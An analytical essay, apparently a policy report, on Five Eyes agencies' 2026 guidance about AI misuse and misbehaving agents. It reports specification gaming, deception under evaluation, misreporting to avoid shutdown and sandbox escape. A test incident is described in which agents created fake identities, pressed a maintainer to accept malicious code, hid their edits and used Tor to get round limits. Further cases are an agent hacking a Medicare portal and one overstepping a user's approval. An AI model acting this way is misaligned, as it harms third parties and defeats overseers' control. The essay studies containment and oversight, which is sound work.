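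There is a good case for starting with the potential victims, because a company that removes an exposed system from the internet is safer from every attacker, whatever tool the attacker has. Safeguards on commercial models do nothing about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Attack tools are also hard to withdraw once they are public. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, which hosted its code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October, though some of the panels belonged to researchers and other legitimate users.

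Resellers, however, depend on accounts with commercial services. The developers who run those services can look for suspicious accounts, much as they do to prevent distillation, but victims can't. A joint text could have recommended such checks without claiming that they would stop everyone.

The US order of June 2026 acted on the models themselves. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the government gave Anthropic no details of its concern, but that the company understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. If that was the reason, the order was a poor remedy, because a bypass would work equally well for American and foreign criminals. The order also cut off citizens of the four allied countries whose agencies signed the statement ten days later.

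The five countries' interior and security ministers discussed AI models in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. The Five Country Ministerial's communiqué refers narrowly to AI "used by malicious actors", and its examples fit that wording. Terrorists can use AI for propaganda, radicalisation, fundraising and planning attacks. Criminals use it in scams, whose rapid growth the ministers attribute largely to AI-enabled technology and more dispersed criminal networks. Hostile states' activities are also "amplified" by advanced technology, including AI.

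The ministers "committed" to work more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models" for cyber security. They "discussed" which characteristics of a model may require more government scrutiny, but didn't commit to any scrutiny and announced no test, threshold or date. The American order two months earlier may help explain why the other four governments wanted the commitment on access, though the communiqué doesn't mention the order.

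Earlier joint texts mention safeguards against misuse but set no standard for them. The 2023 guidelines advise providers to log inputs so that they can investigate misuse, and the January 2024 guidance describes how users used prompts to get around ChatGPT's safety rules. Neither passage specifies what a model should refuse to do or how well its refusals should withstand such attempts.

Neither the June statement nor the August communiqué mentions biological or chemical weapons, and the communiqué refers to chemicals only as ingredients of illegal drugs. The other main joint publications cover securing AI systems or using them to defend networks, so these weapons fall outside their scope. Cyber security agencies also have no special knowledge of pathogens. But their approach to hacking would work poorly against the use of AI to make such weapons. A company can patch its servers before an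 attack, but the public has no comparable way to protect itself from a new pathogen, so much more would depend on developers preventing their models from explaining how to make one.

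## Harm from an AI system's own behaviour

The agencies' main joint text on misbehaving AI systems is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026. Its section "Behaviour risks", which is less than two pages long, covers several concerns of AI safety researchers, but it mentions attackers more often than its title would suggest.

### Shortcuts, deception and surprises

NCSC-NZ and its partners begin with specification gaming. In their example, an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates so that the system never has to reboot.

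Suppose a server needs four updates a month, each with a ten-minute reboot. An agent whose score is the number of minutes of uptime gains 40 minutes by skipping all of them. The designer can change the score to

uptime in minutes − c × number of missed updates

and skipping stops paying once c is greater than 10. The agencies recommend roughly this: developers should test for specification gaming and build security constraints into training alongside performance goals. The trouble is that designers can only penalise the shortcuts they have thought of. Many updates take effect only after a reboot, so the agent could install all four, put off the reboots indefinitely and lose no points.

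The agencies also warn that an agent may go to extremes when nobody has set firm limits, or may misread a vague instruction. In both cases, whoever set the task bears much of the blame.

The Five Eyes agencies also discuss deception, which is more surprising in a cyber security document. They write that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, or when they mistake another situation for one. They attribute this to designers who optimise agents for performance on key tests. They add that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", which means giving false information or hiding their capabilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down, or find a vulnerability and conceal it.

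The last of these worries is emergent capabilities, which are abilities that designers neither programmed nor expected. An agent may also combine its tools in an order nobody foresaw and turn a small error into a large one. The agencies conclude that organisations can't fully assess such risks before deployment.

They cite no study for these claims, and their reading list consists mostly of official guidance, standards and security frameworks. Readers can't tell from the text whether researchers saw deception in one contrived test or in thousands of ordinary deployments.

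### The attacker returns

The section on behaviour opens with a scenario in which the culprit is human. An organisation gives an agent broad write access to install software patches on every device. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions let it delete the logs no matter who asks.

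The insider example describes a real danger, but it is a poor example of an agent misbehaving, because the agent does what the insider wants. A conventional program with a "delete logs" button that anyone could press would fail in the same way. The uptime agent, which goes wrong without anyone misusing it, gets only one sentence. Both examples fit the agencies' definition of behaviour risks as the ways agents may "act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". The agencies end their section with prompt injection and poisoned data.

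The agencies use "rogue agents" narrowly, to mean compromised agents. The causes they list are routes for an attacker, such as stolen credentials, spoofed identities and tampering with the supply chain. In writing about AI safety, by contrast, a rogue AI is usually one that acts against its makers' wishes of its own accord.

The agencies call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems", which run on software and hardware and face many of the same threats as other IT, so they want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks. This approach has much in its favour, because most organisations already have someone who knows how to restrict permissions and keep logs, and few have anyone who knows about misalignment. But a model's learned tendency to take shortcuts isn't in any line of code, so programmers can't correct it the way they can usually correct an ordinary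 software flaw.

Security specialists have a concept that fits better, the insider threat, which covers trusted employees who misuse their access. The agencies apply it to AI agents, but only to those an attacker has compromised.

### Remedies for an agent that may misbehave

The agencies recommend the same main precautions here as against attackers, which are to give agents low-risk tasks and few permissions and to require human approval. They also advise operators to monitor agents continuously and be able to restore an earlier state. Until standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

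Most of this advice would work equally well against a hacked server or a careless employee, but some of the more detailed recommendations make most sense if the agent itself may be the problem. The agencies advise operators to look for discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and to check its reports against independent records. They say the agent should have no write access to logs and no influence over when it needs approval. They also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past guardrails, monitors and human reviewers.

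Such tests are less reassuring if agents behave differently during testing. The agencies suggest varying the timing and conditions of evaluations, which should help, but a capable agent might still distinguish a test from real use. Monitoring agents in real use avoids some of this problem, but it detects harmful behaviour only after deployment.

### How this compares with loss of control

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which about a hundred experts wrote for governments, used "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The phrase doesn't appear in the joint guidance, but it does appear in NCSC-UK's short summary of it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, NCSC-UK tells organisations in the summary to make sure their incident plans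 cover "agentic AI failures, misuse and loss of control".

NCSC-UK evidently means something less severe by loss of control than the International AI Safety Report does. A company can plan to cut off an agent's network access and restore the data if the agent ignores a stop command for an afternoon, but an incident plan is of little use if there is no way to regain control.

The table compares the joint guidance with the main subjects in the debate about misalignment and loss of control.

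| Subject | What the May 2026 guidance contains |
|---|---|
| Specification gaming | A definition, an example and advice on testing |
| Deception and changed behaviour under evaluation | A short description and advice on monitoring, without studies |
| Avoiding shutdown | One example, of an agent that misrepresents its actions |
| Why training produces unintended goals | A remark about optimising for key tests, but no explanation of how such goals arise |
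| Systems gaining power | Agents with excessive permissions, mainly through human error, and a rule that agents must not change their own |
| Systems copying themselves | Nothing, although agents may create sub-agents as part of normal work |
| AI improving AI | Nothing |
| Catastrophic outcomes | The word "catastrophic", for a buggy agent with badly managed permissions |
| Duties on frontier developers | Recommendations to developers of agents, but no obligations or conditions for releasing a model |

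Some of these gaps are reasonable. A company that uses a scheduling agent can do nothing about AI systems that design better AI systems, so a chapter on them would not help it. The missing explanation of unintended goals matters more, even to that company. A manager who thinks agents misbehave only because their instructions are vague will keep rewriting them, when the cause may be how the developer trained the model.

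### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, produced better evidence by accident. Its *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a task such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. They gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

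In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

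Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from that one run. These figures are a poor guide to how often such actions happen, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

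The institute set out to compare two ranges, so its numbers can't separate the possible causes of the agents' deception. It says the agents were trying to complete their task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt implied that no solution existed within the intended scope. But in some runs, agents went beyond that scope even though they had the instructions they needed. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. The institute had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models that had been through alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend.

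This looks like specification gaming in which the agents used deception to try to solve the challenge. Nothing in the report suggests that an agent had any other goal, and the institute is unsure how far the agents treated their targets as part of a fictional test. People did not lose control in the stronger sense, since staff ended every run within an hour of the first alert. However, the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July. General security monitoring detected it when one of the testing systems sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

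### The national agencies respond

The Australian and British agencies responded separately to the summer's incidents, and their statements describe AI behaviour more directly than the joint texts do. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about a test in which OpenAI models had accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data. The notice introduced the episode as a demonstration of "advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques", which made it sound much like hacking.

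Less than three weeks later, the agency described a much smaller incident differently. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. No attacker was involved, and the user, who wanted a class, had not approved removing anyone from the list. In its notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the incident highlighted the risks of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" described in the May guidance, and explained specification gaming.

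The Directorate then repeated the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice would probably not have stopped this user, because booking a gym class sounds low-risk. The harm came from what the agent could do to the booking system. The Directorate's other recommendation, that a person should approve an agent's actions, would have been more useful if the agent had described those actions accurately.

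In an NCSC-UK statement on 4 August, Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, referred to frontier models "carrying out unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, human-like deceptive behaviour". According to the UK Defence Journal, he called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset, and said that detecting problems afterwards would not be enough.

On 20 August the agency followed this with interim advice for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the agency's warning that an agent "does not have common sense or human traits" and may take its goals literally. This is compatible with "human-like" deception, despite a slight tension, because an agent can lie convincingly without an ordinary person's sense of when lying is unacceptable.

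The interim advice is stricter than the May guidance in places. Agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that controls which computers and networks they can reach. For the riskiest work, NCSC-UK recommends a disconnected environment with the tools and information already downloaded. It ranks network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no external access. Operators should write down "red lines" and repeat critical instructions during long tasks, because an agent can lose earlier ones when it compresses its working memory. They should also be able to "pull the plug" at once. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, so they need a way to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

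CIR Magazine's *NCSC* also reported that NCSC-UK was working with partners on formal guidance to replace this advice. That guidance does not appear to have come out by early December, but the national agencies have continued to publish. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announced advice on the software that surrounds a model and turns it into an agent. In the United States, CISA, the NSA and the standards body NIST listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

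### Victims who deployed nothing

The case that drew the most political attention came to light in September, when the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked its Medicare Statistics Portal in June and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was carrying out a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

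The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed at how slowly the company had disclosed it. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later drew on emails and text messages that revealed delays within the government as well.

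The May guidance could have done little to help the Australian government in this case. It advises organisations on the agents they build and run, but this agent belonged to someone else, and the government did not control its permissions, instructions or monitoring. The government could only secure its portal, as it would against a human intruder. NCSC-UK's interim advice is more relevant because it encourages operators to make their agents easy for outsiders to identify, for instance through internet addresses that a victim can look up. This would help a victim find out whom to contact, though it relies on the operator's cooperation.

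Australia's Department of Home Affairs responded with a direction, mentioned in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. Unlike the joint guidance, the direction is mandatory, but it applies to government entities, not AI developers.

### How far containment goes

The July test is a good argument for the agencies' approach. Blocking the agent's access to the open internet would have prevented it from contacting a maintainer, without anyone needing to understand its motives. The institute's first lesson was to tighten network controls.

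Cyber security agencies also don't have to deal with this kind of harm alone. The AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models, and it is studying the July incident as both an alignment and a security problem. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation activity, after security work that NCSC-UK had supported. It seems sensible for the institute to investigate why models misbehave while NCSC-UK helps to contain them.

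The approach is weaker against an agent that looks for ways around its limits, as NCSC-UK concedes in its interim advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the agency's warning that agents may discover flaws in their own technical controls and escape from a sandbox. No agent tried to break out of the institute's sandbox in July, but one used Tor to get past some of GitHub's network restrictions.

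Persistence changes the odds a great deal. Suppose that a network filter and a human reviewer each miss one harmful action in ten, independently of each other. Together they miss one in a hundred, which is reassuring if the agent makes a single mistake. An agent that tries 100 different routes has a much better chance of getting at least one past both:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and the calculation assumes that nobody intervenes after the first 99 failures. An operator who halts the agent the first time either control catches it would cut the risk sharply. The ability to "pull the plug" is therefore more valuable than it may sound, but only if someone is watching and the agent hasn't persuaded them that nothing is wrong. The fake identities in July were an attempt to persuade a human reviewer of this.

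The other weakness is that most of the advice is aimed at organisations that use AI models rather than the developers who train them. Some of the May guidance is for developers, including its advice on specification gaming, which only someone who trains a model can follow in full. But the agencies set no standard for how rarely a model should game its objective, and don't ask developers to hold back one that does so often. The AI Security Institute's role is to evaluate and understand models, which doesn't give it the power to keep one off the market. If a developer releases a model prone to specification gaming, every organisation that uses it has to contain the problem separately, when the developer could have reduced it once, in training, for all of them and for anyone else it harms.
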